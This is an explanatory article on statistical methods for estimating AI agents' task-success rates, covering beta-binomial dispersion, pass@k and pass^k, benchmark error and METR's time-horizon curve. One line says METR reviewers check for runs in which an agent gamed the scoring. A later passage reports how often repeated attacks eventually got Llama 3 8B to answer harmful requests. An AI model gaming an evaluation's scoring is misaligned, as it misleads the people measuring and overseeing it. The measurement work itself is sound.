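# Estimating how often AI agents succeed at tasks, and forecasting how often future ones will

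## What task-completion data contain and what is to be estimated

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, querying a database or writing to a customer. Developers and independent evaluators measure agents by having them attempt each task in a collection several times and recording every attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). People who use these data mostly want to know probabilities that the data don't directly contain, such as how likely the agent is to succeed at a task nobody has tried it on, or how likely next year's agent is to succeed where this year's fails. Estimating these probabilities from the recorded outcomes requires a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how the probabilities vary and how outcomes arise from them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen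 and Fithian, 2026) avoids confusion by using "model" alone only for the statistical model, never for the AI system.

### One row of the table

The smallest unit of data is the run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task. Each run fills one row. In the layout that Nguyen and Fithian use, a row holds the agent's name, the task, the number of the run, the outcome (1 or 0) and the task's human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for it. The task's family, a group of similar tasks, and the agent's release date go with the row. For example, a row might record that an agent released in February 2025 succeeded on its third run at repairing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, a repair that takes people nine minutes. The row doesn't include the agent's own working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion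 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Deciding whether a run succeeded can take judgement. Many tasks have a clear right answer, but others return a score on a continuous scale, and someone must choose the score that counts as success. Runs that fail are recorded as zero, however close they came. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, mostly used the target score that human participants were trying to reach. For a group of eight-hour research problems, it used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which an agent gamed the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

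### Two levels of chance

Chance enters each outcome twice. Somebody picks a task, and tasks differ in how well they suit the agent. Then the agent runs, and the same agent on the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give about the smallest example that has both. A population contains a hard task, which comes up with probability 0.75 and which the agent solves at a rate of 0.2, and an easy task, which comes up with probability 0.25 and which the agent solves at a rate of 0.8. The average success rate is

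0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The agent's success distribution consists of the two tasks' success rates, 0.2 and 0.8, with their weights, 0.75 and 0.25. Its mean is 0.35. Suppose a second agent solves both tasks at a rate of exactly 0.35. If each task drawn gets a single run, both agents succeed on about 35% of runs, and no analysis of the outcomes alone can tell them apart. With two runs per task, the outcomes can distinguish them, because the second agent succeeds on both runs with probability 0.35² = 0.1225, while the first does so with probability 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19.

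In the same example, a single outcome has mean 0.35 and variance 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Luck within a task accounts for 0.16 of this variance (0.2 × 0.8, the same for both tasks), and differences between tasks account for the remaining 0.0675. The between-task share, 0.0675 / 0.2275 ≈ 0.30, is called the dispersion, rho, and is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. Rho is 0 when every task has the same success rate and 1 when the agent solves each task either always or never.

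The between-task share of variance can be much closer to 1 for real agents than in this toy example. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so the between-task share was 0.78. Chance still mattered within tasks, since the agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of those every time.

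### This benchmark, or tasks like these

"The agent's success rate" can mean its average over the very tasks in a benchmark, or its average over a wider population of tasks from which the benchmark is a sample. For the benchmark's own average, enough runs make the error as small as anyone likes. For the population they do not, because running the same tasks again brings no news about the tasks left out. With M tasks drawn independently from the population and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the observed average, taken as an estimate for the population, as

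(τ² + q/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of success rates between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p), the luck within a task. The number of runs divides only q. The number of tasks divides everything.

One simulation drew success rates for 20 tasks uniformly at random between 0 and 1, ran each task 20 times, and got an average of 0.4825. The standard error of this average is about 0.020 as an estimate for those 20 tasks and about 0.073 as an estimate for the population of tasks. Treating all 400 runs as if each came from a different task would give 0.025, roughly a third of the correct value for the population. In a case like this one, money is better spent on adding tasks than on running each task more times. Going from 20 runs per task to 100 lowers the expected standard error for the population only from 0.068 to 0.065, whereas going from 20 tasks to 40, with 20 runs each, lowers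 it to 0.048.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the population of interest. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks rather than sampling them at random, and they often write several variations on one idea. Extra runs on the same tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

### The METR data

Most of the statistical work on agents and task length uses two public releases of run-level data from METR. The first, released with the paper by Kwa and colleagues, has 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 7 are the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench, and the remaining 66 are single-step "software atomic actions" that take 1 to 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. One of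 the long ones is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes a person a working day.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for the second release, leaving 228 tasks in 79 families. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 41,629 runs in the first release and 24,008 in the second. METR initially re-estimated only 14 of the 33 agents it had covered before, which helps explain the drop. The releases share 155 tasks, so finding the same result in both is weaker confirmation than finding it in two separate datasets. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each agent usually has about eight runs at each task; the current procedure launches six.

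METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time for each task. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, this is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts agents' results better. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks in the second release, so it used an expert's estimate for those. Measurements were scarcer for long tasks, covering only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. METR's standard fit nonetheless treats every human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, is among those who have tried to remove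 this simplification.

In these data, a one-hour task is one that takes an hour for a competent person who is new to it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

The 228 tasks carry less information than 228 unrelated tasks would, because they are grouped into families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. For example, an agent that can build a 3 × 3 crossword has a better than average chance of building the 5 × 5 one. The tasks are also unevenly spread across lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the first release has only 14 tasks that take humans between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the leading agents of 2025.

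The population from which the tasks come is also hard to define, but it is roughly self-contained software work that a program can score. METR thinks the tasks it added for the second release probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), changes the mix again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

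Repeated runs clearly show that human time leaves much of the variation in agents' success unexplained. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian checked this across agents, using sets of runs by one agent on one task. If an agent's success rate depended on human time alone and runs were independent, about 60% of these sets should be all successes or all failures, but 83% are.

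### Odds, likelihood and repeated success

A handful of terms recur in every analysis of such records. In the examples, p is the success rate on one task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | the long-run share of runs that succeed | p = 0.8: four runs in five |
| Odds | p / (1 − p) | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Logit | natural logarithm of the odds | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Likelihood | probability of the observed outcomes for a given p | six successes and two failures, in a given order: p⁶(1 − p)², or 0.0039 at p = 0.5 |
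| Maximum likelihood | choosing the p that makes the likelihood largest | p = 6/8 = 0.75, with likelihood 0.0111 |
| pass@k | probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | p = 0.8, k = 3: 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 |
| pass^k | probability that all k runs succeed, pᵏ | p = 0.8, k = 3: 0.8³ = 0.512 |

Analysts use the logit because a straight line fitted to probabilities against task length eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1. A logit can take any value, and every value converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The logit scale also stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as large a step as going from 0.50 to 0.67, since both roughly double the odds.

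When every run has the same success probability p, the maximum likelihood estimate is just the observed fraction, 6/8. The method is more useful when each row has its own p and a formula with a few parameters relates these probabilities to, for example, the time a human needs for the task. If the model treats the runs as independent, the likelihood of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes in its rows, and the fitted parameters are those that make this product largest.

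If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs at a task, squaring its observed success rate gives 0.75² = 0.5625 as an estimate of pass^2. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the square more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The share of pairs of runs in which both succeed is an unbiased estimate. Eight runs make 28 pairs, of which 15 contain two successes, so this estimate is 15/28 ≈ 0.536. The matching estimate of pass@2 is one minus the share of pairs with two failures, or 1 − 1/28 ≈ 0.964. Counting subsets in this way works only for k up to the number of runs, so it cannot estimate pass^20 from eight runs per task. For a set of tasks, one computes the estimate for each task and then averages. Squaring the overall average in the two-task example would give 0.1225 instead of the correct 0.19.

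*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k (at least one success in k runs) as an optimistic bound on an agent's capability and pass^k (success in all k runs) as a pessimistic one. The two can be far apart. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single runs, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of tasks. If every task had a success rate of 0.665, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰), so nearly half the tasks must be ones it hardly ever fails. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on single runs, at 57.37%, but thirty points behind on pass^20, at 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% every time. Average success rates alone are therefore a poor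 guide to which of these agents to leave unsupervised.

### The quantities to estimate

An analyst therefore has three things to estimate: the mean of the success distribution, its spread, and how both change with task length and release date. The mean is the chance of success on a task when nothing else is known about it. The spread, measured by rho, determines how much a success on one run should raise confidence in the next run of the same task. Analysts often describe it with a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. Nguyen and Fithian define a success curve for each agent, which gives its average success rate over tasks with human time t. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve passes through one half. Release dates are used only after the curves are fitted, to forecast how the next agent will perform. By then, the tens of thousands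 of runs have been reduced to one number per agent, which leaves 26 numbers in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis.

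## Estimating a mean success rate and its dispersion from repeated runs

To estimate the mean, mu, and the dispersion, rho, of an agent's success distribution, an analyst needs the number of runs and successes for each task. The analyst also needs a statistical model, usually the beta-binomial, that gives the probability of each possible number of successes for any mu and rho.

### The beta-binomial model

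The model has two steps. First, each task gets its own success rate p, drawn at random from a beta distribution. Then n runs at the task succeed or fail independently, each with probability p. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b are positive numbers. Its mean is mu = a/(a + b). The sum a + b is its precision, phi, so a = mu·phi and b = (1 − mu)·phi. When phi is large, nearly all tasks have success rates close to mu. When a and b are both below 1, the density is U-shaped, and most tasks are either nearly hopeless or nearly certain.

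The variance of a beta distribution is mu(1 − mu)/(phi + 1), and the variance of a single run's outcome is mu(1 − mu). Rho is the first divided by the second, so

rho = 1/(phi + 1), or phi = (1 − rho)/rho,

and the success rates have variance rho·mu(1 − mu). Averaging the ordinary binomial formula over the beta distribution gives the probability of y successes in n runs:

P(y) = C(n, y) · B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b).

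Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n runs succeed, and B is the beta function, which standard statistics packages can compute.

It is easier to see what this formula does by going run by run. If a task has had s successes in m runs, the next run succeeds with probability (a + s)/(phi + m). The parameters a and b therefore act like successes and failures that somebody saw before the first run. The probability of two successes in a row is

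pass^2 = mu · (mu·phi + 1)/(phi + 1) = mu² + rho·mu(1 − mu).

This holds for any success distribution with that mean and dispersion. In the two-task example from the previous section, it gives 0.1225 + 0.0675 = 0.19, as before. For three or more runs, the result also depends on the shape of the distribution, so assuming a beta distribution can change it.

### A fit by hand

Suppose an agent runs eight times at each of four tasks and succeeds 0, 2, 6 and 8 times. The mean is 16/32 = 0.5. Each task has 28 pairs of runs, and the numbers of pairs with two successes are 0, 1, 15 and 28. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 44/112 ≈ 0.393. Solving the formula for rho gives

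rho = (0.393 − 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 0.57,

which corresponds to phi = 0.75 and a = b = 0.375.

The fit also improves the estimates for individual tasks. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, eight failures in eight runs don't establish that the success rate is zero, even though the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. Under the fitted beta, the agent's chance of succeeding on a ninth run is 0.375/8.75 ≈ 0.04 at its worst task and about 0.96 at its best.

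Maximum likelihood uses the full pattern of counts instead of only the pairs. A computer searches for the values of mu and phi that maximize the sum of log P(y) over the tasks. The method works unchanged when tasks have different numbers of runs. For these four tasks it gives mu = 0.5 and rho ≈ 0.58, almost the same as the hand calculation.

This agreement is misleading, because four tasks are too few to estimate rho precisely. Every value from about 0.19 to 0.91 falls within the usual 95% cut-off for the likelihood. The hand calculation's rho is also too small, because the square of an observed mean overestimates mu² on average. Correcting for this raises it to 0.65. More runs at the same four tasks would hardly help, because there would still be only four success rates to compare.

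Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much data is needed to estimate rho. They estimated rho on one half of 99 programming problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The two differed by an average of 0.08 with all five runs per problem, and by 0.09 to 0.11 with two or three. So two or three runs per task are nearly as good as five, and most of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

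Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend many more runs, 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Part of the disagreement may arise because the formula in their main text treats the variance of the observed success rates as the variance between tasks, without subtracting the variance due to chance. If every task had a true rate of 0.5 and got two runs, the formula would give a rho of about 0.33 instead of 0. If the true rho were 0.30, the formula would give about 0.36 with 8 runs and 0.32 with 32, which would look like slow convergence.

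### What dispersion changes

The table shows agents with the same mean, 0.5, and different dispersions.

| rho | phi | Sets of eight runs that are unanimous | Independent runs that eight runs are worth | Chance of success after one success | Tasks unsolved after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.8% | 8 | 0.50 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 4 | 11% | 3.3 | 0.60 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% | 1.8 | 0.75 | 5.6% |
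| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.2 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

A set of runs is unanimous if all of them succeed or all of them fail. With rho = 0, the probability that eight runs are unanimous is 2 × 0.5⁸, the same as the probability of getting eight heads or eight tails in eight flips of a fair coin. The fourth column concerns how precisely the runs estimate mu. The average of n runs at one task has variance mu(1 − mu)[1 + (n − 1)rho]/n, so n runs are as informative about mu as n/[1 + (n − 1)rho] independent ones. With rho = 0.5, eight runs are as informative as 8/4.5 ≈ 1.8 independent runs, and even infinitely many runs at one task would be only as informative as 2.

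### Unanimous runs in METR's data and elsewhere

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous, against about 60% expected from human time alone. This is the strongest sign of dispersion in the data. The expected 60% is much higher than the 0.8% in the table because METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, so most agents have a predicted success rate far from one half on most of them. With no dispersion, a task with a success rate of 0.94 gives eight successes in eight runs 61% of the time.

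Only the excess over 60% needs explaining, and differences between tasks with the same predicted rate can explain it. If every task with a predicted rate of 0.9 really had that rate, 43% of sets of eight runs would be unanimous. If the true rates instead varied around an average of 0.9 with rho = 0.5, 77% would be. Nguyen and Fithian include such a rho in their fuller model, which also estimates each task's difficulty. One effect is that the model no longer counts an agent's eight runs at a task as eight separate pieces of evidence.

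Unanimity varies a lot between benchmarks. On average, an AI system passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, which is similar to the share for METR's tasks. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, the unanimous share ranges from 12% to 64% across four AI systems and two settings. In one setting, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six every time. A value of rho borrowed from another benchmark, or even from another agent on the same benchmark, could therefore be far off.

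Mustahsan and colleagues tested search-equipped versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, running each question 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% accuracy with a rho of 0.304, and GPT-5 averaged 44.2% with a rho of 0.629. They interpret the higher rho as greater consistency and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if rho also rises.

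This misreads rho, which depends on how varied the tasks are as well as on how erratic the agent is. An agent that solved every question 95% of the time would have a rho of 0. The chance that two runs of the same question disagree is 2·mu(1 − mu)(1 − rho), or about 9% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was less consistent by that measure because GPT-4o failed nearly all the time. Rho is useful for comparing agents' consistency only when they have similar means on the same tasks.

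### What a benchmark average is worth

In terms of rho, the variance of a benchmark average with M tasks and n runs of each is

mu(1 − mu) · [rho + (1 − rho)/n] / M.

Adding tasks reduces the standard error more than adding runs per task. Suppose mu and rho are both 0.5 and there is money for 400 runs. Eight runs on each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 0.053, four runs on each of 100 tasks give 0.040, and one run on each of 400 tasks gives 0.025. With 50 tasks, even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error to 0.050.

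Compared with one run per task, repeated runs can divide the variance by at most 1/rho. Zhou and colleagues measured rho for 16 AI systems writing single answers to recent programming problems. Excluding two systems with irregular settings, rho ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. Unlimited repetition could narrow a confidence interval by only 14% for the median system, and by 23% for the one with the lowest rho. They used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes outputs fairly predictable. More random outputs would lower rho and make repetition more useful.

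In the same data, treating all the runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as it should be, because this method treats stable differences between problems as chance. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed budget over as many tasks as possible, but they also give a standard error that treats all runs as independent. With 64 runs per question and a rho of 0.6, that standard error would be too small by a factor of about six for new questions.

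One run per task is best only if new tasks are free. If a new task costs c times as much as a run, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per task amounts to √(phi·c). With rho = 0.5 and c = 64, the best number is eight. Repeated runs can therefore be justified on benchmarks like METR's, where a new task needs a designer and several paid human attempts. They are also the only way to estimate rho.

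### Many attempts at the same task

Sometimes one success is enough, for example when a program can check a proof, or when an attacker needs to get past a safeguard only once. The quantity of interest is then pass@k for a large k. Under the beta-binomial model, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

For a single task with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls by the same factor with every attempt. The average of this chance over tasks falls much more slowly, because the easy tasks are solved early. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have success rates below roughly 1/k. At large k, the average therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates close to zero.

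Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, made this exact. Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is close to D·pᶜ⁻¹, for some positive constants D and c. They prove that for large k the unsolved share is then approximately

D · Γ(c) · k⁻ᶜ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The core of the argument is short. Tasks with success rates above some small fixed number δ contribute less than (1 − δ)ᵏ, which soon becomes negligible. For the remaining tasks (1 − p)ᵏ is nearly e⁻ᵏᵖ, and the integral of D·pᶜ⁻¹e⁻ᵏᵖ is D·Γ(c)·k⁻ᶜ. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the unsolved share follows a power law in k, the density must follow one near zero.

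For a beta distribution, the exponent c equals a, or mu(1 − rho)/rho. If mu and rho are both 0.5, c is also 0.5, so halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts. When attackers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, the share of requests it withstood fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this exception the same way: every request in the set got through within the allotted attempts, so there was no tail of requests with almost no chance of succeeding.

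The mean success rate can rise while the lower tail does not change. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 0.479 to 0.624 in banking support, but the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. Training made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, but enabled it to do few new ones.

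### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Estimating pass@k for a k larger than the number of runs requires extrapolation. A common method is to plot the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line to the points and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points all come from the same runs and differ in precision, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary regression. The extended lines sometimes gave predicted pass rates above 100%.

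Their alternative is to fit a beta-binomial by maximum likelihood and compute pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Easy tasks need few attempts, because whether a success rate is 0.25 or 0.75 makes no difference to pass@1000. The likelihood remains valid under this rule, since the choice of task depends only on outcomes already in the data. But the raw share of successful runs tends to underestimate the mean success rate, because hard tasks get most of the attempts.

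They tested the method on mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to supply the true value. On the mathematics problems, it had the smallest mean squared error for nearly every budget and every k. For some AI systems, that error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so a typical miss was less than a third as large. They could not isolate the effect of the choice of tasks on the real data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

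Their most precise figures come from a simulation with 64 problems, 256 total attempts and k = 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.000017 with attempts spread evenly and 0.000006 with attempts directed at the hardest problems, equivalent to typical errors of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method, which fits a beta distribution to success rates sorted into bins, had errors of about 17 and 5 points respectively. The test was easy, though, because the simulated success rates were uniform between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution. The true pass@1000 was also about 99.9%, so guessing 100% without running anything would have been about as accurate as the new method.

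### When a beta distribution misleads

The worst case for a beta distribution is a benchmark where some tasks are impossible for the agent. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the tasks have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half 0. The mean is 0.15 and rho is about 0.18. A beta distribution with this mean and rho gives the correct pass@2, 0.255, but it gives a pass@10 of 0.59 when the true value is 0.49, and a pass@1,000 of 0.98 when the true value is 0.50. These overestimates occur because a beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly 0, which implies that even the impossible tasks would be solved with enough attempts.

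Eight runs per task are too few to detect the mistake. An agent with a success rate of 0.01 on a task fails all eight runs 92% of the time. With a rate of 0.001 it does so 99% of the time, and on an impossible task it always does. Yet the pass@1000 values for these three tasks are almost 1, 0.63 and 0. The only direct remedy is to make more attempts at the tasks the agent has never solved, which is a good reason for Kazdan and colleagues' sampling rule.

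Another option is to add a parameter for the share of impossible tasks. Kazdan and colleagues tried a distribution with a lump of probability at a success rate of zero. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, multiplies the beta formula by a factor that caps pass@k. Analysts can rarely estimate the size of the lump or the cap from their runs. Levi also fits the same pass@k curves well with a rather different assumption, that repeated attempts at a task become less and less independent. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about why the curve has that shape.

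A beta distribution can still fit well over the range of the data. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the original Qwen3.8-27B had a mean success rate of about 0.517 across all 507 business tasks, and it solved 10.93% of them on all 20 runs, as the previous section reported. A beta distribution that matches both figures has a rho of about 0.45 and predicts that the agent would solve 90.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs. It actually solved 89.35%, leaving 54 tasks with no success compared with about 46 predicted. We would expect a gap in this direction if a few tasks were impossible, but chance could also produce a gap of this size.

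Even a perfectly estimated distribution of success rates predicts only the results of fresh, independent attempts. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, used short attempts at 57 olympiad problems to predict how many proofs AI systems would complete in single attempts eight times as long. One of their predictors fitted a beta-binomial to the short attempts and treated each additional period of work as a new attempt. Its typical error was about 2 out of 171 trials for GPT-5.5 but about 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, which often needed the extra time to finish a proof whose main idea it already had. Adding a separate measurement of how well Opus completed proofs from a given idea reduced the error to about 3.

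### Dispersion after allowing for difficulty

So far rho has described differences among all the tasks in a set. Part of these differences is predictable, since a task that takes a person ten hours is usually harder than one that takes a minute. An analyst who knows each task's length can give it its own predicted rate, m, and then ask how much the true success rates vary around m. This remaining dispersion is smaller, and the two are related by

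1 − rho(all tasks) = (1 − R) · (1 − rho(remaining)),

where R is the variance of the predicted rates divided by mu(1 − mu).

For example, if half the tasks are short, with a predicted rate of 0.9, and half are long, with a predicted rate of 0.1, then mu = 0.5 and R = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If all tasks of the same length had identical success rates, the remaining dispersion would be 0, but rho across all tasks would be 0.64. If the remaining dispersion were 0.3, rho across all tasks would be about 0.75. Using 0.75 as the dispersion of a beta distribution around each predicted rate would count the effect of length twice.

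Ignoring the remaining dispersion can also cause large errors. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) predicted from the text of a mathematics question how likely an AI system was to answer it correctly within a given length of output. With a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments), treating each predicted rate as the true one gave an average pass@10 of 0.901, compared with an observed value of 0.514. They then put a beta distribution around each predicted rate and got 0.521. They corrected the average of the predictions in the same step, so dispersion accounts for only part of the improvement.

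The values of rho in this section therefore measure different things. Those from GAIA and the programming problems include all the differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's rho includes only what remains after allowing for each task's estimated difficulty, so it should be smaller for the same data. An analyst who knows nothing about a task should use the first kind. If the task's length is known, the analyst needs the dispersion among tasks of that length and a curve that gives the predicted rate.

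## Fitting success against task length with a logistic curve

METR predicts an agent's success rate on a task from how long the task takes a human. It uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. Each agent's curve has two parameters, the 50% time horizon (h) and the slope (β).

### METR's procedure

Kwa and colleagues introduced the procedure, and METR still uses it with small corrections. For each agent, the analyst does the following:

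1. Score every run as 1 or 0, and compute S, the share of runs that succeeded, for each task.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each task's human time, t.
3. Give each task the weight w = 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.
4. Find the h and β that maximize the weighted log-likelihood, Σ w · [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the predicted success rate,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

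which is the same as saying that the logit of p equals β(ln h − ln t), a straight line in the logarithm of human time.

Because the formula uses the share S, a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with six. The procedure treats runs as independent given the human time. Nguyen and Fithian say this assumption is certainly wrong, but point out that the fitted curve can still describe average success at each length well.

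At the maximum, the weighted sum of the predicted success rates equals the weighted sum of the observed ones. If a change to the slope lowers the predictions for some tasks, h has to move to raise the predictions for others. Both problems described later in this section affect the fit through this balance.

The weights account for the correlation between an agent's results on tasks in the same family. A family of n tasks has a total weight of √n, so METR's largest family, with 20 tasks, counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would suit predictions about a randomly chosen task, and weighting all families equally, which would suit predictions about a randomly chosen family. The previous section's formula for correlated runs also applies to correlated tasks. With a correlation of 0.2, a family of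 20 is worth 4.2 unrelated tasks and a family of four is worth 2.5, compared with 4.5 and 2 under the square-root rule. The rule is therefore about right if the correlation within families is near 0.2. The choice of weights matters little in practice, since METR found that dropping them changes time horizons by less than 10%.

### Reading the two parameters

The formula is easiest to read in terms of odds:

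p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 and the success rate is one half. The parameter h sets the curve's location, so doubling it with β fixed moves the whole curve right by one doubling of task length. The parameter β sets how fast success falls, because each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β.

The reciprocal, 1/β, measures the spread of the curve. The logistic curve results if the agent can manage tasks up to some maximum length on each run, and the logarithm of that maximum varies across runs and tasks with a logistic distribution centered on ln h. This distribution looks much like a bell curve and has a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. For β = 0.8, that is 2.27, or a factor of about 10 in human time.

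This spread reflects differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and imprecision in METR's human times, as well as how erratic the agent is. The first two make success fall more gradually as recorded length rises. In the discussion of *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, METR researchers say that the fitted slope reflects both effects.

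Interpreting a slope requires knowing the base of its logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, so their slopes are 0.69 times those for the natural logarithm, and a natural slope of 0.8 becomes 0.55. Using 0.55 in a formula meant for natural logarithms would give the agent in the next example an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes instead of the correct 21.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the curve to the results of the people who had supplied the human times, and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to another task. Still, it means that a person working for eight hours does not automatically get an h of eight hours.

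### Two parameters fix every horizon

Solving the formula for t gives the human time at which the predicted success rate is p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. An agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8 therefore has an 80% horizon of

120 × (1/4)^(1/0.8) = 120 × 0.177 ≈ 21 minutes.

The same two numbers give all its other horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
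| 99% | 23 seconds |
| 90% | 7.7 minutes |
| 80% | 21 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 20% | 11.3 hours |
| 10% | 31 hours |

The 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), and the 20% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by the same factor, which is 5.7 in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

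So METR reads the 80% horizon off a curve fitted to the results on all tasks, rather than measuring it separately from tasks on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. As a result, an agent that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR warns in a January 2026 commentary on its method.

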